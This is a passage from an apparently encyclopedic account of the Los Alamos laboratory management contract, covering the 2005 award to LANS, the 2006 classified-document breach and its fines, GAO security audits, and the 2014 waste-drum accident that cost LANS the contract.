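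The low weight for past performance favoured the university. A bidder's record over the previous five years counted for less than a tenth of the total points, and the university's record included the lost hard drives and the shutdown. Nuclear Watch also complained that the university could copy much of its bid from its existing contract and pay for the bid out of fees it had already earned. The group wanted to take 100 points from science and divide them between past performance and business operations.

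In January 2005, Nuclear Watch called for fines for security violations and for the operator to pay for any future shutdown. The department finished its procedure for fining operators over classified information the same month. But under the new contract, the government would still pay most of the laboratory's costs by reimbursing the operator.

The draft also caused a dispute over federal inspection. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) proposed to judge much of the laboratory's work by the operator's systems and overall results, and to check individual tasks less. It exempted security and nuclear operations, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, still objected to what it called "unnecessary and ill-advised contractual limitations" on the government's right to inspect. NNSA assured the board that it did not intend to limit its oversight,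 and amended the draft. The final contract let NNSA decide at any time how closely to oversee any activity.

### A larger fee to attract a rival

For a time the university seemed to have no serious competitor. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, said it would not bid, and the University of Texas and Texas A&M systems then withdrew. According to UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins*, the department offered to raise the fee about ninefold, to as much as $79 million a year, to attract more companies. Lockheed Martin returned in the spring of 2005 with the University of Texas as its partner.

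Officials presented the larger fee as a reward for good performance, but they also needed it to attract companies to bid. The university had run Los Alamos as a public service. It used its fee, about $8 million a year, to pay for oversight and costs the government would not reimburse, kept a reserve against losses, and returned the rest to the laboratory for research. A company would want a profit for managing a dangerous site with a poor reputation.

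NNSA issued the final request for bids on 19 May 2005, with a deadline of 19 July. Government Executive's *Energy boosts contractor share at Los Alamos* (2005) reported that the defence company Northrop Grumman was also pursuing the contract, but the final contest was between two teams. Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas led one. The other was a joint venture called Los Alamos National Security LLC (LANS), made up of the University of California, the engineering and construction company Bechtel, and two companies experienced in running nuclear sites, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International.

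Przybylek's board spent five months evaluating the bids and reported to Tom D'Agostino, a senior official in NNSA's weapons programme, who made the decision. On 21 December 2005 the department announced that LANS had won. A former laboratory employee told Guinnessy (2006), in *LANL has new boss*, that many observers had expected Lockheed Martin to win.

D'Agostino said the winning bid would bring the laboratory's academic and business sides closer together. Government Executive's *University of California keeps contract to manage Los Alamos* reports that he declined to say how security would differ from the university's arrangements, citing restrictions on revealing a bid's contents. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether LANS had offered better security than Lockheed Martin, or how much security had influenced the choice.

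### The university's place in LANS

NNSA required the partners to form a separate company. They chose a limited liability company because it was flexible and suited a partnership between a public university and private companies, according to *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007). LANS had little money of its own and no significant staff apart from the laboratory's workforce. NNSA had chosen it entirely for the skills and commitments of its parent organizations, which had to guarantee its performance.

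The university kept a great deal of control. The university and Bechtel each appointed three of the six members of LANS's executive committee, and one of Bechtel's three came from the smaller companies. The university's chair could break ties on most decisions. The university also nominated the laboratory's director and most of its senior science managers. Michael Anastasio, who already ran Livermore for the university, became the first director under LANS.

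Responsibility for security moved towards the companies. Bechtel nominated the deputy director, and the three companies nominated the senior managers for business and operations. Bechtel's vice chair, or someone the vice chair appointed, had to chair the board's security committee. The university had wanted partners partly for their expertise in security, safety, business services and the management of projects and nuclear facilities. The laboratory still had a single director, as McSlarrow and Brooks had advised, but the partners divided the work under the director.

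### The new terms

LANS took over on 1 June 2006. The department had allowed bidders to propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, according to the Department of Energy. The contract signed by the National Nuclear Security Administration set the maximum near the top of that range for the first three full years and then reduced it:

| Term | University of California | LANS |
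|---|---|---|
| Maximum annual fee | $8.7 million in fiscal 2004 | $73.3 million in fiscal 2007, falling to $59.5 million in fiscal 2013 |
| Part that depended on performance | Up to $5.2 million in fiscal 2004 | 70 percent, or about $51 million in fiscal 2007 |
| Length | Repeated extensions without competition | About seven years, with up to 13 more for good performance |
| Legal operator | The university itself | A separate company, with a guarantee from its parents |

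The amount the contractor could lose through a bad rating therefore rose about tenfold, but the fixed part of the fee rose too. In fiscal 2007 LANS would receive about $22 million for managing the laboratory even if it earned no performance fee, unless NNSA made a separate deduction for a serious failure. That was two and a half times the most the university could have earned for excellent work in fiscal 2004.

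Eklund and Oakley described the partners' financial risk as modest. The government reimbursed nearly all costs, and federal law protected the operator against liability for nuclear accidents. LANS could lose money through fines, fee reductions and costs the government refused to reimburse, but the partners had agreed to a maximum fee that they expected to cover such losses.

NNSA also required LANS to build security into the planning and management of all its work and create a contractor assurance system. This system had to include rigorous self-assessments, outside reviews, data that might reveal a problem early, and investigations of the underlying causes of incidents. The parent organisations had to approve and monitor it, and NNSA's contracting officer had to have electronic access to its results. LANS could not rely on federal inspections in place of its own. The parents also had to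 submit a yearly plan for overseeing the company, for which the government would pay up to $3.1 million for fiscal 2007.

These requirements addressed a weakness, since the university's supervisors had missed the purchasing problems and some of its senior people had not known they were responsible for security. But the requirements depended on the operator to report its own failures honestly, and two employees had recently falsified an inventory.

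### The arguments at the time

Supporters of a competition thought the university had grown complacent because it had never faced one. Representative James Greenwood, who chaired the 2003 hearing, said it had been "lulled into a state of irresponsible complacency". His colleague Billy Tauzin called competitive bidding "one of the most powerful cleansers of management problems". Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico wanted the laboratory's business management to equal its science, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Los Alamos labs may go up for bid* (2003).

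Deutsch argued that the government should tie money to its demands. The performance standards for fiscal 2003 contained 40 objectives, only one of which dealt with business controls, and the department could not say how much of the fee depended on that one. Deutsch told the hearing that the document that set these standards mattered more than any promise "because it is where the money is". His argument supports a larger performance fee only if NNSA ties enough of it to security and business management. Brooks opposed giving each area a fixed percentage of the fee because he wanted reviewers to judge the laboratory as a whole.

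Bidders could also cite their industrial experience. BWX Technologies and Washington Group ran four of the department's five safest sites, according to the team description in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). However, a good safety record does not show that a company can protect secrets from its own employees.

One objection to the award was that the university had stayed. Danielle Brian, who led the Project On Government Oversight, said in a statement quoted by Government Executive that Lockheed Martin "wasn't a great alternative" but that she expected "a continuation of the era of chaos". Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, Abraham's successor, insisted that this was a new contract with a new team. The department had never meant to exclude the university, though. Abraham had urged it to bid and had ordered that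 any new operator keep the existing workforce.

Brian had earlier argued for a different safeguard in *POGO's comments to the Draft Request for Proposals*, asking NNSA to bar the winner at Los Alamos from bidding for Livermore so that the two weapons laboratories would compete intellectually. NNSA awarded the Livermore contract to the same four partners in 2007.

Brad Holian, the Los Alamos physicist who had criticised the shutdown, thought the laboratory's problems had been exaggerated. He told the American Physical Society's newsletter, APS (2006), that other major laboratories had similar levels of safety and security, and that the competition looked like "a drive to privatize". McSlarrow and Brooks had conceded that the losses looked larger than they were, because federal rules valued missing property at its original price, even a 35-year-old forklift. But they also thought losses were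 low because employees were honest, since the laboratory's controls would not have caught a much bigger theft.

Others feared that profit would distort the science. *Lab proposals requested* (Taylor, 2005) reports that Representative Tom Udall, whose district included Los Alamos, thought the request for proposals favoured a corporate structure and worried that employees would leave. Przybylek replied that good operations and good business "aren't the enemies of great science; they enable it". Holian expected more emphasis on making plutonium pits and less on research, but did not expect the new operator to change much about how the laboratory was run.

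## The 2006 removal of secret documents and security under LANS

On 17 October 2006, four and a half months after LANS took over Los Alamos, local police answered a call about a fight at a trailer park and found classified weapon documents in one of the trailers. The trailer belonged to Jessica Quintana, a 22-year-old archivist who had worked at the laboratory for a subcontractor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant*, the police found a man wanted for a probation violation hiding there. They searched the trailer and found drug paraphernalia and computer drives along with the documents.

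Accounts differ on how much was taken. Nuclear Watch of New Mexico obtained a summary of a laboratory briefing that listed 228 double-sided documents on paper and 408 on the drives, but the Los Angeles Times could not confirm those numbers. The UCSD Guardian later reported 1,219 pages. The material reportedly came from a vault in the division that tests weapon components. According to the Daily Nexus' *UC to Refute DOE Fine Over Nuclear Lab Violation* (2007), Quintana said she had taken it to catch up with her work, which included scanning classified papers, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. She had apparently taken electronic copies and printouts, so a check of the originals would probably have found nothing missing, as in the Wen Ho Lee case.

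### The controls that failed

The Energy Secretary asked the department's Inspector General to find out what the government and its contractors had done to protect the documents. The resulting report, *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, drew on interviews with more than 80 people. In September 2005 the laboratory had begun scanning old weapon documents into a searchable archive, one of 95 such projects. Quintana did most of the scanning in a vault-type room, where people work as well as store secrets. The room held racks of classified computers.

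None of the USB ports on those computers had a lock, a seal or a software block, so anyone who could reach the racks could plug in a portable drive and copy files. After the Lee case in 1999, the then Energy Secretary had ordered the weapons laboratories to make such copying physically impossible. Staff elsewhere at Los Alamos had taped over ports or disabled them in software, but many of the laboratory's roughly 2,700 classified work areas still had open ones. The Energy Department had never added the 1999 order to its general computer security policy.

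The laboratory also had lockable racks, which it bought after a security incident in 2002, but managers later decided that computers inside a vault did not need to be locked up. Laboratory officials told the Inspector General that a locked rack would have kept the archivist away from the ports. The inquiry concluded that this would most likely have prevented the electronic theft.

In March and April 2006, before the contract changed hands, members of a computer discussion group at the laboratory exchanged e-mails about the ports. One member wrote that it would be "a simple matter to plug some recording device" into a port. The group copied NNSA's site office on the exchange, so both the operator and its overseers had a written warning.

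The archivist took the paper documents by a different route, using a fast classified printer. Her job was to scan and index, and contract officials said she had no reason to print anything. But the person who set up accounts had given every user access to the printer, and the room was so noisy that her colleagues could not hear it running. They had also grown used to seeing her at the computer racks, because the administrator let staff open them to restart machines.

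Supervision was weak. One security officer was responsible for a network that covered 22 square miles and served about 150 people. The officer seldom visited the room, did not know about the scanning project, and left most of the work to deputies whom the officer considered inexperienced. Some of the people who ran the computers approved their own changes. The laboratory asked its organisations about such cases, and about 80 percent replied. Of the people identified, 62 percent could have been supervising their own work. The subcontractor had brought in three of its own scanners, as its contract required, although NNSA policy prohibited connecting privately owned equipment to the classified network.

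Federal officials did not catch any of this. NNSA's site office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's classified computer systems. They read the security plans but did not visit the rooms to check that they matched. The department's independent inspectors normally examined these systems every two years, but had not done so for about four years. The inspectors blamed the 2004 shutdown, other assignments, and a moratorium on inspections while the contract passed from the university to LANS. The change of operator therefore helped delay an inspection that might have found the open ports.

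The Inspector General nevertheless considered the apparent root cause to be the archivist's disregard of the rules. That explains the decision to take the documents, but it does little to excuse the controls. The government had ordered the ports closed seven years earlier because it knew that a trusted employee might ignore the rules.

### Which operator was to blame

The scanning project began before the handover on 1 June 2006 and ran until August. The department concluded that the university had been in charge when the archivist copied the files. According to the Daily Nexus, the department wrote in its violation letter that it had asked the university in March to deal with the ports, that the university had not done so by 31 May, and that the archivist had already downloaded the files by then. Government Executive's *University of California agrees to Los Alamos fine* (2007) also placed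 the lapse shortly before the university lost its contract.

The university replied that it was not solely responsible, because the breach had happened shortly after LANS took over. The dates of the copying support the department's position. But LANS had not closed the ports either, and they were still open in October. During the transition, LANS had listed cybersecurity as a "preexisting condition", a problem it had inherited and lacked the resources to fix quickly. The university, which was one of LANS's parent organisations, had put few of NNSA's computer security requirements into practice.

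On 13 July 2007 NNSA proposed to fine the university $3 million and LANS $300,000. In an announcement reproduced by Government Technology, the department said the $3 million fine was the largest such penalty it had ever assessed, and blamed management deficiencies at both contractors. Each had to answer for violations under its own contract, which probably explains most of the difference between the fines. The university set up the project and supervised it for about nine months, and LANS ran it for the last three months.

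NNSA cited the university for five violations, including failing to protect the ports, leaving responsibility for the project unclear, setting no security requirements for the scanning, and supervising the subcontractor's staff poorly. At $100,000 each, five violations would have come to only $500,000, so NNSA presumably counted some of them over several days.

NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) confirmed the $3 million fine in September. The university asked a court to review it but settled in December. It paid $2.8 million, dropped the court case and accepted responsibility, according to NNSA (2007). In a statement quoted by CBS News, it conceded that "further protections could and should have been provided". GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reports that the government assessed penalties on both contractors but does not give the amount LANS finally paid.

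The university's payment equaled about a third of the most it could have earned for running the laboratory in fiscal 2004. The fine proposed for LANS was about 0.4 percent of its maximum fee for fiscal 2007.

### The compliance order

The day before NNSA proposed the fines, the Energy Secretary issued a compliance order requiring LANS to take 14 actions by December 2008. The order went well beyond the scanning project. LANS had to draw up a single plan to correct every known weakness in its computer security and its protection of classified information, and review progress each quarter. It also had to implement all of NNSA's computer security requirements, obtain new approval for every classified computer system, and address a culture in which some managers and employees neglected the protection of secrets.

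If LANS disobeyed the order, the department could fine it up to $100,000 per violation per day, so a three-day delay on one item could have cost as much as the fine proposed for the breach. In September 2007 LANS submitted a plan with 27 actions, and in January 2009 NNSA's site office certified that LANS had completed everything in the order on time. The department imposed no further penalties.

GAO doubted in June 2008 that the effect would last. Most of the 27 actions were one-time tasks, such as putting reprimands in personnel files, rewriting the policy on escorting visitors into vaults, and documenting that managers had talked to their staff about security. The threat of daily fines would also end once LANS finished the list. The order got the listed work done by a fixed date, which several earlier reform plans had failed to do, but it could not make LANS maintain the improvements afterwards.

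### Fewer secrets to guard

LANS also reduced the number of things it had to protect. In January 2007 it set up a task force to destroy or consolidate classified media, documents, weapon parts and vaults. By March 2008 the laboratory could report large reductions, but LANS was not responsible for all of them:

| What the laboratory reduced | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable classified media | From 87,000 pieces to about 4,300 | From 2003, mostly under the university |
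| Vault-type rooms | From 142 to 111 | Probably almost all under LANS; the Inspector General counted 139 in late 2006 |
| Areas holding the most strictly protected nuclear material | From nine to one | GAO gave no starting date |
| Old classified documents | About 1.4 million destroyed | Since June 2006, according to laboratory officials |
| Classified weapon parts | Nearly 30,000 destroyed | February 2007 to March 2008 |

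In January 2008 laboratory officials told GAO that the cut in media from 87,000 pieces was among the improvements they had made since June 2006. Five months later GAO established that 87,000 was the peak in 2003. The university had reduced the total to about 20,000 by the end of the 2004 shutdown, so it made roughly four-fifths of the cut. LANS cut at most about 16,000 pieces, though that was still more than three-quarters of what it had inherited if the total had not changed much between the shutdown and the handover.

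The programme was based on the idea that employees lose track of things when they pass them around a large site. In fiscal 2007 the laboratory built a "super vault-type room", staffed by security specialists, which soon held 65 percent of the accountable media. The specialists also did classified scanning, printing and mailing for other staff. Before that, the scientific divisions had mostly run their own vaults and kept their own records. If the room had existed a year earlier, the archivist might have worked among people whose main job was security.

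The laboratory also made copying harder by removing the functions that let classified computers create or copy portable media, and by starting to install machines built without them. Staff loaded the contents of old disks onto the classified network before destroying or archiving the disks. These measures are engineered controls in the strict sense. Laboratory officials also applied the term, more loosely, to random searches and drug tests, which may deter an employee from taking a document but do not make it impossible.

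Removing the copying functions was the change most relevant to the 2006 incident. Reducing the number of disks would not have stopped the archivist, who made new copies.

#### What the reductions left out

In early 2008 the laboratory estimated that it still had about nine million classified documents and 6,500 pieces of classified media outside its tracking system because they did not need individual tracking. It had more untracked media than tracked media.

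GAO also found that some of the apparent progress had little to do with security. The laboratory closed 77 buildings in fiscal 2007, but only two contained anything classified. One of the two had six vault-type rooms and was replaced by a building with 11, though officials said the new building met more modern security standards.

Some weapon parts were too large or awkward for approved containers, and the laboratory kept them in 24 non-standard storage areas. The department's independent inspectors had criticised these areas in 2003, 2007 and 2008. The laboratory aimed to eliminate all 24 by August 2008, but under its plans one would close months late and four would stay open. The computer system that tracked plutonium and uranium was more than 20 years old, and could not detect some internal transfers in time to stop too much material from accumulating in one place. The laboratory planned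 to upgrade it by February 2010 for $3 million.

NNSA objected that GAO implied nobody was dealing with the remaining problems. It pointed to the reductions and the engineered controls, and said that other weapons sites also had trouble storing odd-sized parts. GAO acknowledged the progress but questioned whether it would last, since the laboratory had let earlier improvements lapse. *Nuclear Security* (Aloise, Barkakati and Wilshusen, 2008), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, called the laboratory's ability to sustain its gains "unproven". Managers had given security similar attention after the 2004 shutdown, but police found the archivist's drives less than 18 months after that shutdown ended. GAO also declined to treat a drop in reported incidents after fiscal 2006 as a trend, because the period was too short.

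### What the fee rewarded

The larger fee under the LANS contract was supposed to make the operator care about results. GAO found that the share tied to security differed greatly between parts of the fee.

For fiscal 2007, the year police found the documents, NNSA set aside nearly $2.7 million for specific security targets. LANS earned $2.4 million of it, or almost 90 percent. This was possible because an operator could meet most of the targets even while someone was taking secrets out of a vault. About $1.2 million depended on completing the milestones in a yearly security plan, $670,000 on accurate inventories of nuclear material, $560,000 on satisfactory ratings from inspectors, and $270,000 on milestones for computer security.

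LANS did lose money over the breach, however. NNSA had a separate sum of just over $10 million for leadership and overall performance, which officials awarded using their own judgement. NNSA had increased this sum because of the breach, and it gave LANS only 35 percent of it. LANS lost about $6.6 million as a result, some 20 times the fine NNSA had proposed. GAO attributed the low rating directly to the October 2006 incident.

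For fiscal 2008 NNSA offered $1.43 million for specific targets in physical security, less than 3 percent of the $51.3 million that LANS could earn for performance:

| Target for fiscal 2008 | Available fee |
|---|---|
| Milestones in the yearly security plan, such as publishing policies, training staff and maintaining equipment | $800,000 |
| Ninety percent of the milestones on a construction project to protect nuclear material | $400,000 |
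| A satisfactory overall rating in the site office's yearly survey | $200,000 |
| A plan for modernising security | $30,000 |

GAO classed everything except the last $30,000 as payment for complying with existing requirements. A senior NNSA security official told GAO that compliance did not show that a security programme worked. The site office had not told LANS what the modernisation plan should contain. NNSA offered another $1.2 million for computer security, which it now measured separately, and $10.3 million for leadership. Security was one of 20 criteria for the leadership money, and NNSA had not decided how much weight to give security.

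GAO recommended that LANS write a long-term security plan and that NNSA tie a meaningful part of the fee to carrying it out. The case for this is good, but LANS stood to lose more than the small sums tied to security targets. The leadership money was a much stronger incentive. However, officials could reduce it only for failures they knew about, and they had learned of the 2006 removal through a police search for something else. An operator paid this way has reason to prevent leaks, but it also benefits when they go undiscovered.

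### The computer networks

Laboratory officials acknowledged to GAO that moving secrets from disks to the classified network replaced a physical security risk with a computer security risk. They said they would control the new risk by protecting the network and limiting access. GAO tested both of the laboratory's main networks over the next two years.

The first was the unclassified network, which had more than 13,000 users and held sensitive material such as export-controlled data and personal records. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2008), the laboratory could detect possible intrusions and required strong proof of identity to enter the network. But once inside, a user could create a simple password that provided another way to reach some sensitive information. The laboratory's scans for weaknesses did not cover the whole network and left out sensitive applications. It had given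 access to 688 foreign nationals, 301 of them from countries that the department classed as sensitive, including China, India and Russia. Some could log in remotely. GAO made 52 recommendations, 41 of them in a version with restricted circulation.

The classified network was separate from outside systems, so the main danger to it came from insiders. GAO's audit of the network ran from November 2008 to July 2009, overlapping with the end of the compliance order, and covered five systems critical to weapons work. The auditors found that the laboratory gave users more access than their jobs required, managed some passwords poorly, did not always encrypt data as NNSA required, and did not log all the events that might reveal misuse.

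The laboratory also had no inventory of the classified files on the network and did not mark individual files with their level of secrecy. GAO concluded that the laboratory therefore could not know whether unauthorised people were reading classified information or authorised people were misusing it. Los Alamos had spent years learning to account for its disks before it moved much of their contents to this network. Removing the copying functions still made it harder to carry data away, but investigators might struggle to establish what a dishonest employee had looked at.

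The audit also supports GAO's earlier doubts about the compliance order. LANS had obtained new approval for all its classified systems, as the order required. Yet according to the security plans for four of the five systems, nobody had assessed all the known threats to them. The laboratory had found 104 weaknesses in the five systems through its own tests but had not yet written plans to correct them, and GAO's tests found others that the laboratory had missed. NNSA had certified the order as complete while these problems remained.

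GAO blamed much of this on how the laboratory divided authority. Each division secured its own computers, and the central computer security office could not force any of them to follow policy. LANS had brought disks and documents under central control, but not the network.

Funding was also disputed, and the government shared responsibility for that problem. On 27 September 2006, three weeks before the police search, the directors of the three weapons laboratories warned NNSA that a planned cut in computer security funding would create unacceptable risks. For fiscal 2008, Los Alamos asked for $27 million for computer security and received $18 million. NNSA replied that it had weighed the risks and had limited funds. But inspectors had found in 2007 that NNSA had no formal method of allocating the money by risk.

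The laboratory spent $433 million on the classified network from fiscal 2001 to 2008, in 2009 dollars, but about three-quarters went on supercomputing. Spending on the core programme to protect the network fell from $10.3 million in fiscal 2002 to $4.5 million in fiscal 2008, even as staff moved more secrets onto the network. Those figures omit some management costs that the laboratory could not separate from its unclassified work. A new operator could reorganise this programme, but most of the money came from NNSA.

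NNSA generally agreed with the audit but argued it was too early to judge whether the improvements would last. At NNSA's request, GAO recommended that it look again 12 months after the compliance order took effect.

In a later case, a Department of Energy investigation found in 2012 that LANS had not properly controlled sensitive information connected with a classified shipment (ExchangeMonitor, *LANS Issued Final Notice for Lack of Control of Classified Matter*, 2015). The department cited failures in controlling the matter, in investigating the incident and in the laboratory's self-assessments, which overseers had criticised repeatedly since 2003 (Department of Energy, 2015). NNSA proposed a fine of $247,500 in May 2015 and reduced it to $192,500 in July.

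## How LANS lost the Los Alamos contract

LANS lost the Los Alamos contract mainly because of a badly packed drum of nuclear waste, weak safety controls on plutonium work and poor management. Fines for mishandling secrets never threatened the contract. NNSA had wanted a new kind of operator partly because of the laboratory's security failures, but it rated physical security there satisfactory or better in the years when LANS was losing the contract.

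### The pause in plutonium work

The first serious trouble was over criticality safety, the practice of keeping plutonium in amounts, shapes and arrangements that cannot start an accidental nuclear chain reaction. In June 2013 the laboratory stopped most work in its main plutonium building because of weaknesses in its criticality-safety programme. In its *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2013), NNSA said that managers' inattention and delay had contributed to the pause and slowed the restart.

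Most of the work remained stopped throughout fiscal 2014. According to NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014), some of the laboratory's safety limits were not properly justified because its criticality evaluations contained errors, and its labels on nuclear material did not meet the relevant standards. The laboratory had more criticality-safety staff than ever, but many were junior engineers. NNSA had reduced the year's target from finishing four development pits to starting one, and LANS did not start it.

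NNSA credited LANS with stopping the work but thought it had managed the restart badly. The pause did little to reduce LANS's fee at first. For fiscal 2013, NNSA rated the laboratory's leadership "very good" and its operations "satisfactory", and LANS received $51.9 million, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014).

### The waste drum

The drum held transuranic waste, material contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Los Alamos sent such waste to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the country's only repository for it, which is 2,150 feet down in a bed of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A different company ran the plant.

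The waste in this drum included nitrate salts, which supply oxygen to a fire. The Energy Department's Carlsbad office had told Los Alamos to pack such salts with an inorganic absorbent, such as clay cat litter, which does not burn. The laboratory's written procedure instead called for an organic absorbent made from wheat, according to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). Workers who followed the procedure therefore mixed the salts with a fuel, and the organic liquid they added to neutralise acid was also a fuel.

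The drum failed after about 70 days. Chemists from several national laboratories later showed that similar mixtures could heat themselves at temperatures below 100°C. According to the Department of Energy's *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015), heat from the reactions probably sped them up, and gas built up until it forced off the lid. Hot, radioactive material then spilled into the storage room. The investigators found no evidence that a truck fire in the mine nine days earlier had set off the reaction. They could not be completely certain of the cause, partly because Los Alamos had not fully documented how it treated the waste.

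An underground air monitor sounded an alarm at 11:14 p.m. on 14 February 2014. Nobody was working in the mine, and 11 people were on the surface. The ventilation system automatically sent the exhaust air through filters, but some of it bypassed the filters through two leaking dampers and escaped outdoors.

The monitor was the only one working underground, but it had failed a test four days earlier, so the control-room operator assumed that it had malfunctioned again and switched it off. Staff did not find plutonium-type contamination on the air filters until 7:15 the next morning, and managers then waited more than two hours to tell the 153 people on the surface to take shelter. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 21 workers. The Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the release posed no public health concern.

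The repository stayed shut for nearly three years, so sites around the country could not ship their waste there. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) estimated that the accident would cost nearly $1 billion, including delays to cleanup projects elsewhere.

#### Who was responsible

The department's accident board found that the local root cause was LANS's failure to follow its state waste permit and the Carlsbad office's instructions. LANS had no effective process for writing, reviewing and changing procedures, so nobody caught the error about the absorbent. The board also faulted NNSA's field office at Los Alamos for inadequate oversight.

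The repository's operator had also contributed to the release into the open air. It had let the ventilation equipment deteriorate, and some employees said they had put off tests because a failed test might stop work. Two of the four LANS partners at the time, URS and Babcock & Wilcox, were also partners in the operator.

New Mexico proposed $54.3 million in penalties in December 2014, including $36.6 million for violations at Los Alamos. The department and LANS at first argued that the state had no authority to impose the Los Alamos fine. They settled in January 2016 for $74 million, then the largest settlement between a state and the department, according to the Associated Press (2017).

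The settlement exceeded the proposed penalties, but much of the money went to public works. The department agreed to pay $34 million to repair roads on the waste routes, according to the Department of Energy's *Certificate of Completion for Settlement Agreement and Stipulated Final Order*. The department said a further $2.5 million went to monitoring storm water around Los Alamos and $3 million to outside reviews of environmental compliance. Taxpayers therefore bore much of the cost of the contractors' violations.

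### The fee for fiscal 2014

LANS could have earned about $63.4 million for fiscal 2014, and it received $6.25 million. Jacobson (2015), in *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*, gives enough detail to show how NNSA reached that figure:

| Part of the fee | Available ($ million) | After the ratings ($ million) | Paid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
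| Other national security work | 8.0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Science and environmental work | 8.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leadership | 8.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Fixed fee | 17.1 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Fee for work for other agencies | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Total | 63.4 | 41.6 | 6.25 |

The ordinary ratings cost LANS about $22 million. NNSA then declared a "first degree" performance failure, citing damage and cleanup costs of more than $2.5 million, and took away another $35 million. This penalty mattered more than the ratings because it took money from the fixed fee and from what LANS had earned for good weapons work. Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016) reported that LANS had received $18.2 million in performance fee for the year, but that was the amount before the penalty.

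The cut was much larger than the minimum critics had asked for. In the Project On Government Oversight's *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (2014), the group and Nuclear Watch had urged the Energy Secretary to cut the incentive fee at least in half. But the $57 million LANS lost was only about 6 percent of the newspaper's estimate of the accident's cost.

The department also took cleanup work away from LANS. Nartker and Fletcher (2014) reported in *DOE Breaking Out Cleanup Work at Los Alamos* that four cleanup managers had lost their posts as the department prepared to move the cleanup to its environmental office. A separate contractor took over that work in April 2018. One of its parent companies, BWX Technologies, was also a partner in LANS.

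### The lost contract years

For several years LANS had earned contract extensions without much difficulty. For fiscal 2008 it received most of its fee and a one-year extension, according to NNSA (2008). For fiscal 2012 it scored 68 percent when it needed 80, but the NNSA official who decided the fee waived the requirement and granted a one-year extension anyway. Nuclear Watch discovered the waiver only after suing for the full evaluation. Congress then required NNSA to report future waivers to congressional committees, which in Nuclear Watch's view effectively ended them.

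LANS did not earn a one-year contract extension for its work in fiscal 2013 or fiscal 2014. Because a waste drum from Los Alamos had burst, NNSA also took back an extension that LANS had already earned, so the contract would now end in autumn 2017.

LANS narrowly missed earning another year on its contract for its performance in fiscal 2015. It needed at least 51 points out of 100 in each of six areas but got 49 in operations and infrastructure. In a memo of 11 January 2016, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, told employees that LANS had fallen short in safety, management systems and cybersecurity. In May 2015, an accident at an electrical substation had injured nine workers, one of them critically.

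LANS had failed three times to earn another year on its contract, and one year it had earned was revoked. Together these reached the contract's limit of four failures, so even an excellent rating for fiscal 2016 could not have kept LANS at Los Alamos until 2026. NNSA let the contract run out rather than terminating it early, although ExchangeMonitor later described it as cancelled. NNSA kept LANS on until the end of October 2018 while it chose a successor.

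LANS thus lost the chance to run the laboratory for almost eight more years. At the $63.4 million available for fiscal 2014, it could have earned up to about $500 million in fees over that time, almost nine times the amount cut from its 2014 fee.

### How much security counted

In its evaluation for fiscal 2013, NNSA mentioned "missteps" in security but said the laboratory had sustained high performance in physical security. In the summer of 2014, the department's independent inspectors found that the most strictly protected nuclear material was adequately guarded. LANS failed an inspection of its readiness for computer attacks that year, but NNSA concluded that it had met expectations for computer security.

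The new security perimeter around the plutonium building counted against LANS as a construction project that ran late and over budget. Work stopped in 2012, and the project needed a new budget and schedule. LANS finished it in May 2014 for $244.2 million, $23 million more than the original budget, after putting off about $750,000 of the work. NNSA allowed the system to operate in February 2014 with extra protective measures and in March without them, and inspectors confirmed that summer that it worked. The overrun was evidence of poor project management, and the delay left the laboratory waiting longer for better protection.

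Computer security may have mattered more in fiscal 2015. McMillan named it as one of three weak areas, and LANS missed the required score by only two points, so better computer security might have earned it another year on the contract. Even so, LANS would probably have kept its contract if the drum had not burst. The accident led to the loss of one year that LANS had already earned and contributed heavily to its failure to earn another.

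### Was the for-profit model to blame?

Leone (2018), in *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos*, called the LANS years a "decade-long experiment" in running the laboratory as a business. Several people who knew the laboratory thought the experiment had failed. Nuclear Watch pointed out that LANS's fee for fiscal 2013 was more than six times what the University of California had received, "for no apparent improvement in contract management".

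Tyler Przybylek, who had led the evaluation of the bids in 2005, conceded to Physics Today that something must have been wrong with the model. He had expected Bechtel to bring better systems for finance, purchasing and personnel, and the companies to insist on doing things properly because their fee depended on it. Neither happened as he had hoped. Poor control of purchasing had been the main reason for opening the contract to competition, yet a former deputy director faced a three-year ban from government contracting for not promptly disclosing her husband's consulting agreement with the laboratory, which suggests how far LANS fell short.

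Robert Kuckuck, the last director when the university ran Los Alamos alone, said that industry "did not send its A team" and that its managers saw no future for themselves there. Another former official, who spoke anonymously, said the laboratory's scientists soon realised that they could outwait the managers Bechtel rotated in and out. Rudman's panel had made a similar point about energy secretaries in 1999. Greg Mello, who runs the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, objected that the director was also president of LANS. The same person therefore had to bring in more revenue for the company's board and give the government an impartial yearly judgement on whether its warheads were safe and reliable.

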